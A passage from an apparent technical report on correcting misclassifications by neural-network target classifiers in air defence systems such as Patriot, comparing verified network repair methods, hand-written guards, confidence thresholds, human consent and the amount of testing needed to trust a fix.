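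Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on other foggy digits, reaching 79.5 percent, but lost 3.2 points. With worse settings it lost 31.4 points. The guarantee therefore made the repair more dependable on the 100 chosen digits but did not produce the best classifier of foggy digits overall.

The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of inputs that vary. For realistic networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur could calculate the regions only along lines or across flat, two-dimensional slices.

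### REASSURE

Fu and Li argue that keeping the change in weights small is the wrong aim, because even a small change can alter outputs everywhere, as it did in the two-measurement classifier. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each faulty region.

In one example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should stay between 0 and 2. In one region the output is 3x1 + x2 − 1, so the input (0.9, 0.9) gives 2.6, which is too high. The algorithm finds the smallest linear adjustment that brings the whole region within the limits, which is to subtract half of each input from the output. This lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7.

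If the adjustment applied everywhere, it would also change correct outputs. For example, the input (0.2, 0.9) lies outside the faulty region and gives 1.0, which the adjustment would lower to 0.45. REASSURE therefore adds a "support network", a few neurons whose output is 1 inside the region and drops to 0 across a narrow margin around it. Where the support network gives 0, the patch adds nothing, so (0.2, 0.9) still gives 1.0. Because the patch fades out across the margin, it avoids the jumps in output that Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can cause.

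Fu and Li prove that, for networks built from ReLUs, REASSURE can always find a patch for a faulty input (completeness) and the patched network meets the stated requirement throughout the repaired regions (soundness). They also prove that if the margin is narrow enough, regions that do not touch the repaired ones keep exactly the same outputs, and any neighbouring region that met the requirement before still meets it (limited side effects).

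These theorems leave some gaps. The proof shows that a narrow enough margin exists but doesn't give its width, which Fu and Li leave to future work. Outputs near the boundary may change freely in a neighbouring region that has no stated requirement. Outputs inside the repaired region that were already acceptable also change. In the example, the output for (0.6, 0.5) was 1.3 before the patch and is 0.75 after it. Both are allowed, but the change would affect anything downstream that depended on the old number.

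REASSURE's patches can also be too narrow. Fu and Li corrected 100 of a digit-reading network's errors on 10,000 test images, and accuracy rose from 98.0 to 99.0 percent. The 100 corrections account for the whole gain, so the patches fixed almost none of the other errors.

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found the same weakness with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause an error. On two simple networks that recognize digits, REASSURE corrected every example it was given whenever it finished in time, but it corrected at most 10.8 percent of new examples made from the same original images. In a weapon, a patch like this might correct the network's error on the recorded track of the lost aircraft but not the same error on the next aircraft.

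### Patches beside the network

Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, also does not change the original weights. For each recorded failure, engineers define a box containing every input whose numbers each differ from those of the failing input by no more than a set amount. A separate piece of code, the indicator, checks whether a new input lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the code adds the output of that box's patch, a small separate network, to the original network's output.

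The algorithm trains each patch using a verification program, which calculates an upper limit on how far any wrong label's score could exceed the right label's score anywhere in the box. Training lowers this limit. Once it falls below zero for every wrong label, the patch is proven correct for the whole box. If training stops making progress, the algorithm cuts the box in two and tries again on each piece.

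The indicator is in effect a hand-written rule, since anyone can read the limits of the box and check whether a recorded input falls inside. If the patches were active only inside their boxes, engineers would know exactly where the correction applied, and testers could concentrate on those boxes. But Chi and colleagues also want protection against attacks on other images, so outside the boxes they apply the patches that match the label the original network chose. They measured no loss of accuracy from this, but it means the correction is no longer confined to the boxes.

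APRNN, an architecture-preserving method from 2023, changes a network's existing weights but not its structure, which would suit a weapon whose computer has no room for a larger model. In Chi and colleagues' tests on a small image network, it corrected every listed example and never lost more than 7.2 points of accuracy. On VGG19, a much larger image network, it corrected 1,000 examples but lost 82.1 points, leaving the network hardly able to classify anything else.

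### Collision avoidance, the favourable case

Researchers often test repair on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks take five inputs: the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or do nothing because there is no conflict. According to *Prophecy* (2025), a paper on extracting rules from networks, safety requirements for ACAS Xu take the form "if the input satisfies A, the output must satisfy B." An engineer can write A as a range of distances, angles and speeds.

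Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired one of these networks, N2,9, which has 13,350 weights. In certain situations it should have given one of two pieces of advice but sometimes gave another. The relevant region has five dimensions, which was too many for their method, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices through it. The calculation took 21 seconds. The repaired network was still correct on all 5,466 test points that the old one had handled correctly, while fine-tuning introduced errors on 650 of them.

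The repair also corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 known violations outside the ten slices, leaving 290 uncorrected. Because a slice has no thickness, the proof covered almost none of the five-dimensional region. The evidence that the repair worked elsewhere came from testing.

Fu and Li used a simplified version of the system with three inputs and about 3,000 weights. They required the network to advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They expressed this requirement as limits on the other aircraft's position and heading, found 87 faulty regions within those limits, and repaired all of them in about two and a half seconds. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 percent.

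To look for side effects, they tested the mirror-image situation, in which the aircraft approaches from the right. All 79 regions that had been correct there stayed correct. This was an easy test for a local patch because those regions are far from the repaired ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method repaired the same 87 regions but reduced accuracy to 85.6 percent.

Chi and colleagues later tested several methods on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated a different requirement. PatchPro, with a patch as large as the original network, corrected every violation in the test and changed none of the network's advice on 5,000 other inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method changed 88.8 percent of that advice on average, and REASSURE changed 85.1 percent. On N2,9, which Sotoudeh and Thakur had repaired without any measured drawdown, their method changed 94.9 percent of the advice.

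These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Part of the difference may come from the requirement, and part from counting every change of advice instead of only changes for the worse. REASSURE's theorem rules out any change in regions that do not touch a repaired one, so either most of the test inputs lay in or next to repaired regions, or the margin in this test was too wide. Chi and colleagues do not explain it.

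In each of the three papers, the researchers' own method had almost no side effects on these networks, while competing methods had more. Inventors often get such results when they run the comparison themselves, because they know how to tune their own method. A weapon's makers should not rely on any of these results until someone without a stake in the method has repeated the test on the weapon's own network.

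### Larger networks

For larger networks, researchers usually give up part of the guarantee. Fu and Li repaired a version of AlexNet, a photo classifier with about 60 million weights, by attaching the patch to a layer near the end. The patch then affects only photographs with similar features at that layer, but these can include photographs that look very different. Chi and colleagues used a similar method on VGG19 and another image network, ResNet18. They corrected up to 1,000 examples with no measured drawdown, but without any proof.

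*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest repair method with a guarantee, was applied to BERT and DistilBERT, two networks that classify text. It changes a single layer of 768 by 768 weights. Engineers supply a list of faulty inputs and a list of protected inputs whose labels must stay the same. The algorithm treats the effect of a small weight change as linear, calculates the smallest change that meets the requirements of both lists, and repeats the process until the network classifies the faulty inputs correctly. In four experiments, it corrected every faulty input (47 to 108 per experiment) and kept the label of every protected input (200 to 800 per experiment).

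Other inputs fared worse:

| Network and task | Weights (approx.) | Method | Inputs corrected | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 0.7 million | One-layer repair (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 752 | 5.3 points |
| AlexNet, photographs | 60 million | REASSURE (Fu and Li) | 50 | 1.8 points |
| DistilBERT, sentiment of reviews | 66 million | WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | 108 | 8.6 points |
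| BERT, sentiment of reviews | 110 million | WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | 105 | 7.3 points |
| DistilBERT, whether one sentence implies another | 66 million | WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | 47 | 16.2 points |
| BERT, whether one sentence implies another | 110 million | WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | 50 | 13.8 points |

The other inputs used to test WARP were ones the network had classified correctly just before the repair, so every error on them afterward is a regression. Without the list of protected inputs, accuracy on other inputs fell almost to zero. A weapon's makers could put every recorded missile on the protected list, and WARP would keep those labels, but it would not guarantee the label of an unrecorded missile.

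An independent comparison found less favourable results for repair in general. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods, most of them without guarantees, on five image networks. No method corrected errors best while also preserving accuracy, robustness, fairness and the original network's correct answers. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole network on better data generally corrected more errors than methods that changed chosen layers or neurons. They were also the only group that improved accuracy on average, though only slightly.

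In tests by You and colleagues, the methods also became less effective as networks grew. Arachne, which searches for better values for a few suspicious weights, corrected 12.7 percent of the test errors of an 8-layer digit network but only 0.34 percent of those of a 249-layer photo network. REASSURE could not be used on some of their networks because the version they tested needs at least three fully connected layers in a row.

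In an interview study, companies gave two reasons for not using repair methods. Practitioners distrusted the published results because researchers had used different data and sometimes repaired a network with the same images they tested it on. Practitioners also worried that a method might fix the errors but damage something else.

Repair methods that offer no guarantee can still correct many errors in large networks. *RepTran* (2026) describes a search for better weights in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The search repaired up to 95.2 percent of faults and introduced errors in less than 5.7 percent of the cases that had been right. Even a fraction of those new errors could be too many in a weapon.

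AI agents can now carry out some repairs. In *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), researchers damaged two image networks in ways such as flipping or reordering some of their weights. Agents told that there was a fault repaired the network in 41 of 42 runs. Agents not told whether there was one repaired 14 of 24 damaged networks. This kind of damage has a definite remedy, which is to undo the change. A network that misclassifies a friendly jet as a missile may have no damaged part to restore. It may instead have learned the wrong boundary between jets and missiles from its training examples.

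For language models, researchers have also developed ways to edit single facts. Some layers work roughly like a memory in which the name of a subject retrieves information about it, so methods such as ROME and MEMIT change the weights that hold one association. Hsu and colleagues note that these methods have no formal guarantees. They also have known side effects. If an edit changes a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model may still place its head office staff in France, or it may wrongly place other French companies in Italy. A long series of edits can damage the model more generally.

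### Describing the faulty region

For ACAS Xu, people can describe the faulty situations in numbers that mean something. But a photograph for AlexNet consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour at each point of the image, and nobody can say which combinations show a squirrel. A classifier that works on raw radar echoes would have the same problem. No engineer could specify which echoes mean "friendly jet descending towards its base", which is why the weapon would need a neural network to recognise one.

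Researchers who repair image networks use substitutes such as lists of images, small boxes around them, or lines from a clear image to a foggy one. A box around the Tornado's recorded echoes would cover the same approach with a little more noise, but probably not another Tornado arriving from a different direction, which is the case the correction is for.

*Prophecy* finds rules that link patterns of active neurons to features that people recognise. Engineers could use these rules to describe the region in more human terms, for example as all inputs in which the network detects a descending aircraft. But this approach relies on the faulty network to detect the feature. If the Tornado's track did not activate those neurons, the region would leave out the case that prompted the repair.

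A weapon's designers could also give the network processed measurements, such as speed, height, angle of descent and IFF reply, instead of the raw echoes. The classifier would then be much more like ACAS Xu, and engineers could specify a region of inputs and repair the network's behavior there with a guarantee. However, the network would lose any information that the processing removed from the echoes, and that information might be what distinguishes a jet from a missile. The choice of inputs matters more for later corrections than the choice of repair algorithm, and designers have to make it before the first failure.

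Even with meaningful measurements, someone must decide how large the repair region should be, which can be difficult in practice. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes repairing a safety certificate after a new obstacle appears. The certificate is a mathematical proof that a system under a network's control will stay out of danger. In tests on two control systems, repair was impossible when the region was 0.6 times its normal size. Repair took less than 15 seconds at normal size, but at 1.2 times normal size it took 95 seconds on one system and 160 on the other.

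A region of inputs that is convenient for the algorithm can still be the wrong one to repair. In the invented rule for anti-radiation missiles, raising the minimum angle of descent from 5 to 12 degrees spared 26 friendly aircraft but missed three of the ten missile types. Suppose engineers instead repaired a network, requiring it to label as an aircraft everything that gave no IFF reply and descended at 5 to 12 degrees. A sound repair would guarantee that label for all 26 aircraft, but also for the three missile types, so the network would miss them every time.

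For the F/A-18, engineers might not know what kind of region of inputs to describe. If the missile track was false, a valid proof covering fast jets near Karbala would address the wrong problem.

Engineers who write an exception by hand have the same problem. They can prove that their code ignores every silent track descending at 5 to 12 degrees, but they still need intelligence officers to tell them whether the enemy has a missile that dives at 8 degrees.

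## Restrictions placed around a learned classifier

Developers can also leave a faulty network's weights unchanged and limit what its labels can trigger. Commanders restricted Patriot in a similar way in 2003, when they barred crews from using automatic launcher modes and the Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire. These orders took effect before anyone had explained why the system mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Nobody needed to understand the code to impose them, so it did not matter that engineers had written it by hand.

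Mode restrictions and rules of engagement should carry over to learned classifiers. A launcher that needs an operator's consent will wait for it whether three written conditions or a million learned weights produced the missile symbol. A restriction that only blocks launches also has more predictable side effects than retraining. It may let a real missile through, but it cannot make the weapon fire at an aircraft it would not have fired at before. The exception is a restriction that people misunderstand, as happened when crews kept their launchers on standby and an order to ready them had the effect of an order to fire.

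Readable code helps people choose the right restriction. Once the RAF board had traced the Tornado's label to the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, commanders could have restricted fire at that kind of target without restricting fire at others. With a network, engineers may know only that one input produced a wrong label. They then have to restrict more than they need to, or run enough tests to find out which other inputs produce errors.

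### A hand-written veto

A guard is a small program between the classifier and the launcher that can block a launch but not start one. For example, a guard might block fire at any object that has answered an IFF query in the past minute, or that is flying along a return corridor at the published speed and height. Engineers can read these rules and list the situations they affect, even if nobody can do that for the classifier.

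The first rule would not have saved the Tornado, because its transponder had failed and would have given the guard no signal to act on. The corridor rule might have worked, because the jet's crew was following the published procedure. A rule against firing near a friendly aircraft with working IFF might also have worked, since the other jet in the pair reportedly had it. However, an enemy missile could avoid being fired on by flying in the corridor under one rule, or near a friendly aircraft under the other.

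A speed check, the obvious guard because ballistic missiles fly much faster than jets, might not have protected the F/A-18. If interference between radars created a false trajectory, a check that used the speed from that track could have received a missile's speed.

Engineers working on self-driving cars have studied this problem of shared data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design in which a neural network drives, while a hand-written program checks laser measurements for obstacles and brakes if the network misses one. Engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance, and from that they can work out how fast the car can go and still stop in time. The new design also lets the program use the network's lane detection, so the car doesn't have to brake for obstacles in other lanes.

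Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles holds if the borrowed information is independent of the network's obstacle detection, but fails if it comes from an earlier stage that obstacle detection also depends on. Suppose a fault at that stage has made the network miss an obstacle. If the same fault makes the guard fail 80 percent of the time, and half of those failures lead to a crash, 40 percent of such cases end in a crash. An independent guard that works as designed would prevent all of these crashes. A guard for the F/A-18 would therefore have needed a different sensor, or at least a radar that was not part of the interference.

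The car's guard has an easier task than a guard for Patriot would. It only has to detect that something is in the way, without identifying it, and its only response is to stop the car. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. An air defence crew usually knows that something is there and needs to know what kind of object it is, which the network was meant to determine. A simple guard can still be useful if it detects a few situations in which firing is almost certainly wrong.

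### Confidence thresholds

Engineers can also let the classifier decide only the cases in which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and refer the others to a person. A network usually turns its scores into one number for each label, with the numbers adding up to 1, and engineers read the largest as the classifier's confidence, the probability that the label is right. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides by itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers selective risk too.

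Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this exchange with a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It mislabeled 708 of 10,000 test photographs. Gogulapati ranked the photographs by how evenly the network had spread its probabilities over the labels, and referred the most uncertain ones first:

| Coverage | Photographs decided by the network | Errors among them | Selective risk | Photographs referred | Network errors among those referred |
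|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 3.12% | 1,000 | 427 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% | 2,000 | 610 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% | 3,000 | 665 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 5,000 | 700 |

The first 1,000 referrals remove 427 errors from the network's share. Lowering coverage from 80 to 50 percent takes another 3,000 referrals and removes only 90 errors.

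Those errors are now referred to a person, who may not correct them. If the crew confirms the network's label every time, the total returns to 708 errors. At 80 percent coverage, a crew that changes no correct labels leaves 403 errors in total if it corrects half of the referred errors, and 159 if it corrects nine in ten.

Eight errors remain even when the network classifies only the half of the photographs on which its confidence is highest. If a shootdown came from a high-confidence error like these, no practical threshold would have prevented it. Engineers can easily check for this by running the recorded track through the network again and reading its confidence, and they should do so before proposing a higher threshold as the correction.

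A threshold is only as reliable as the confidence score it uses. A score is calibrated if, for example, the network is right in 90 percent of the cases where its confidence is 90 percent. Gogulapati's network was overconfident: its confidence averaged 98.1 percent on a set of 1,000 photographs, but its accuracy was 92.4 percent.

Calibration matters less for referral than how well the classifier ranks its cases by confidence. A perfect ranking would put every error at the uncertain end, so referring 708 photographs would have removed all of Gogulapati's errors. But referring 1,000 left 281. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study this gap. They tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number. It made the confidence figures much more accurate but hardly changed the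 order of the cases, so a person would have received nearly the same ones. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the order most.

Adding information to a score does not always improve it. Gogulapati added a measure of how far the network's internal features for each photograph lay from those typical of its label. At 50 percent coverage, the combined score accepted 34 errors, compared with eight without the added measure. The test used one network, trained once, and a different distance measure might have worked better.

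Thresholds can also come with a statistical guarantee. With 1,000 labeled examples to set the threshold, Gogulapati could keep the error rate below 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, while the network classified 84.8 percent of the test cases. With 250 examples, that share fell to 70.8 percent. But the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples.

In war, a classifier will often face conditions unlike those used to set its threshold. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted photographs, and on medical images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data, the ranking of cases by confidence deteriorated and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds that under new conditions a threshold may refer far too many cases, or let the classifier decide unfamiliar ones. A threshold that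 engineers set with tracks from one theatre could therefore send the crew more cases than they can handle in the next, or hardly any.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A separate detector could refer any track that does not resemble the training examples, however confident the classifier is. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors instead measure either how unsure the classifier is between the labels it knows or how unusual its internal features are. A network that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat, because it never had to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both.

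Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 image networks. With each threshold set to pass 95 percent of familiar images, the detectors also passed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. A feature-based detector did barely better than chance at flagging pictures of dogs as unfamiliar to a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

The common remedies helped only in part. Larger networks with more training data improved slowly, and ensembles did not remove the problem. Adding a category for "anything else" worked when the new objects resembled the examples in it. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown objects could recognise bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice. Engineers could use such a category for false tracks if they had recordings of the kind of interference they expected, but could not count on it for other kinds.

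Training a network to give low-confidence outputs for unusual inputs also lowered its accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have handled. Radar images can change in similarly harmless ways. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which uses radar images of vehicles, notes that a higher viewing angle shortens the targets' shadows and may shift their radar signatures. A detector might then flag a familiar object as unusual because the radar viewed it from a different angle.

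Suppose a detector had wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar tracks in the 2003 war, and each of the 41,000 coalition sorties had produced one such track. Crews would have had about 2,050 flagged friendly tracks to examine in a campaign with nine ballistic missile engagements. That workload might be acceptable over a month and across 60 units, if the flags did not arrive together. The detector might still not have flagged the Tornado, because its track closely resembled a missile's.

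### Limits on place, time and target

Commanders can avoid some unfamiliar inputs by using the classifier only where engineers have tested it. Project Maven's early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, according to ARI, and the system was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the team added satellite images of that country. A geographic limit would have prevented the use of the old version there.

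A classifier's errors are unlikely to undermine limits on place and time, because those limits depend on a map and a clock. For example, a battery might be allowed to use automatic mode only in a sector with no friendly air routes, or only during hours when no friendly aircraft are due. Someone has to keep the flight schedule current, and an enemy who learns the permitted hours can attack outside them.

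Limits on target type are weaker, because whether they apply usually depends on the classifier's own label. As with Patriot's rules of engagement, such a limit protects a misclassified object only if it covers the label the classifier wrongly assigned. A ban on automatic fire at anti-radiation missiles would keep the system from firing automatically on a Tornado mislabeled as one, but it would not stop a crew that chose to fire, as the crew did in 2003.

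### A simple backup

Another arrangement, Simplex, combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers understand well, and a monitor that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of it on a small rover and on a pole balanced at the end of a rotating arm.

A neural network normally balanced the pole. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and pole. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which, by a cautious estimate, the simple controller could still recover. At 1 the simple controller took over, and the network regained control only after the index had fallen to 0.1. In one trial, a strong push made the pole start to fall while the network was in control, and the simple controller brought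 it upright again.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do everything the main controller does. For an air defence battery, the backup could be a short set of written rules that permits fire only at very fast objects on a steep ballistic path. It would let through cruise missiles and probably most anti-radiation missiles, but it would be much less likely to hit a landing jet.

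The monitor is harder to design. Nesti and colleagues consider its missed alarms more dangerous than its false ones, because a missed alarm leaves the unverified controller running in an unsafe situation. They could detect that the pole was about to fall by measuring its angle, but a classifier's monitor can't detect a wrong label on a track this directly, because wrong and right labels look the same.

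Equipment faults are easier to observe. A monitor could switch a battery to the backup rules when the battery lost its data link, or when known friendly aircraft stopped answering IFF. This might have helped the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reported that sailors who did not know about the ship's IFF faults had taken over the watch while the F/A-18s were returning. An automatic switch to stricter firing rules would not have depended on the previous watch telling them about the faults.

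A battery has no fallback state that is always safe, unlike a balanced pole or a parked car. Holding fire avoids shooting down friendly aircraft, but it may let a missile kill the people the battery is defending. The backup's designer has to choose whether it will favour firing or holding fire, and the right choice depends on whether missiles are expected that day.

### Asking a person first

Requiring a person's consent to every launch has practical advantages, apart from any legal duty to keep human judgment in the decision. The requirement needs no trigger because it applies to every launch. The crew also does not have to understand how the network arrived at its label. It has to decide whether the object is a missile, using the object's speed, height and course and what other units can see. The officers who spared the second F/A-18 in 2003 did so by examining flight data.

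Hawley doubts that having a person at the controls achieves much by itself. American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the control station was enough to meet it. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew can refuse to fire but doesn't know enough to judge when it should.

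He is also no longer sure what training would be adequate. An Army general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and people are bad at watching for rare events.

Frequent requests for consent relieve the boredom but can make approval a habit. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with obscure error messages. Operators had to press a key to continue, and some did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator kept restarting the machine and gave a patient repeated overdoses. A Patriot crew could form the same habit if a confidence threshold referred hundreds of harmless tracks to them.

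Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give the main reply to Hawley in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, arguing that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. One of their case studies compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently because their doctrine, training and certification differ. The Defense Science Board took a similar view in 2005, when it called for more operator control of Patriot and said this would require new software, displays and training.

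Hawley's evidence partly supports this reply. Before 2003 the Army taught crews to trust the system without question, and it could change that training. He wants training built around "tough cases" that make operators work out when the system is wrong. But he reports that errors persisted in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. A new failure of a learned classifier is likely to be a situation that crews have not trained for.

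Poor displays can mislead even highly trained pilots, according to CSET, which published the study by Kahn and colleagues. A useful display for a learned classifier would show the crew the measurements and their sources along with the label and confidence figure. An operator who sees little more than "missile, 98 percent" has only the network's own confidence figure for judging whether the label is right.

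The Gettysburg shootdown came about a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study. The crew, not Aegis, made the wrong identification, so the incident does not refute the study, but it does show that human consent can fail even when the error did not come from the machine. Commanders should therefore treat a crew's consent as a safeguard only after exercises have shown how often that crew rejects wrong labels and how often it rejects right ones.

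Consent also takes time, and ARI wants Congress to guarantee a minimum decision time of five seconds. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the figures may be too low for a crew that has to consult another battery. ARI would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, which could include Patriot at the moments when a mistake is most likely.

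If 12 ballistic missiles arrive together and one operator spends seven seconds on each, the operator reaches the last one after 77 seconds, when it may already have landed. Hawley accepts that such an attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on controlling each step, and he considers both too little and too much trust in automation dangerous. The Defense Science Board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But it expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, so commanders could not choose one mode for the whole campaign.

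One compromise is to require human consent for every target except ballistic missiles. This would have given operators time to question the Tornado's label, but the system could still have fired automatically at the F/A-18 because it had reported the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

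## How much testing a correction needs

Whether engineers correct a weapon with a new rule, a retrained network or a guard, someone has to decide when crews can rely on it again. That decision rests on the claims that the old failure is gone and that no worse failure has replaced it.

To test the first claim, engineers start with the recorded failure. A corrected classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it processes the track of the lost aircraft, so repeating the test adds no evidence. Engineers learn more from similar tracks that they did not use to make the correction. The second claim covers everything else the weapon may meet, so to support it, engineers need a large number of ordinary cases without an error.

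### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 trials on average, and the trials are independent. Its chance of making no error in one trial is 0.999, so its chance of making none in 3,000 trials is 0.999 raised to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A classifier with a higher error rate would have an even smaller chance. If a classifier makes no errors in 3,000 trials, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

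In general, after n trials without an error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Errors during the test also raise the bound, to about 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two at 95 percent confidence.

The Defense Science Board's figures for 2003 allow a rough estimate of how often Patriot shot down coalition aircraft. If all 60 units had been able to observe all 41,000 coalition flights, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, but many units were out of range of many flights. If we assume two million observations for illustration, the two shootdowns amount to one per million observations.

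To show that a corrected Patriot has a lower error rate, the Army would need three million trials without an error, or one and a half times the two million assumed for the whole 2003 war. The choice of two million matters little, because the ratio is the same if each sortie counts as one trial. The old rate is then 1 in 20,500, and the test needs 61,500 sorties without an error.

A period without errors after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. Even if the Army had changed nothing, a system with an error rate of one per million would have a 13.5 percent chance of making another two million observations without a shootdown. The old rate is also uncertain, because two errors in two million observations are compatible with any true rate from about 0.12 to 3.6 per million.

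A good correction can also fail the test. A correction that halved the error rate to one in two million would give the system only a 22 percent chance of completing three million trials without an error. Even one that cut the rate tenfold would fail about one time in four. The Army could plan a test that allows one error, but that test would need about 4.7 million trials.

There is far less evidence about missed missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Even if all nine count as successes, the true miss rate could be as high as 28 percent. If a correction made Patriot miss one missile in five, there would still be a 13 percent chance of nine successes in another war of the same size, and the problem would go unnoticed.

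### What testing cannot reach

Engineers worked out the limits of this kind of testing for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail about once every ten billion hours on average. To see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for an average of 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

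Finding and fixing errors during the test does not help much. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment and extrapolated to the reliability an aircraft needs. Testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last bug that had to be removed.

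The gains shrink because frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones for later. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Most growth models also assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do "unbounded" harm, and that only a long run without a failure can show that a fix did no harm.

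They also calculated that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running as long again without one. By the same formula, a corrected Patriot that had just completed three million trials without an error would still have a 40 percent chance of at least one error in the next two million, about as many observations as in the 2003 war. Passing the test would make the correction credible, but it would not guarantee a war without mistaken shootdowns.

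Air defence software is in some ways easier to test adequately than airliner software. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simpler and safer design may leave people more exposed to the enemy. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A track classifier may be one of these systems. At a tenth of a second per track, a computer could run three million recorded tracks in about three and a half days.

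The hard part is obtaining three million tracks that resemble those of the next war and finding out what each object really was. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

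### Confidence before the test

Engineers usually know how they built the system, what they changed and how earlier changes turned out. Bayesian statistics combines prior beliefs based on this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few people could justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian methods require only one or two statements that an assessor can defend, and then use the least favourable probabilities that fit them.

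*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives an example in which an assessor wants 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million runs. The rule of three requires 300 million runs without a failure. But if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the system fails a hundred times less often than that, 75.5 million runs without a failure are enough.

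The same method works for a target of one error per million tracks. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that the corrected classifier makes at most one error per 100 million tracks. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 percent chance that its error rate is exactly one per 100 million and a 10 percent chance that it is just over one per million. The odds that it meets the target are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each trial without an error improves the odds slightly, because an error would have been slightly more likely at the higher rate. After about 755,000 trials without an error, the odds reach 19 to 1.

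The number of trials depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most one per 100 million | Error-free trials needed for 95% confidence that it is below one per million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,970,000 |
| 70% | 2,120,000 |
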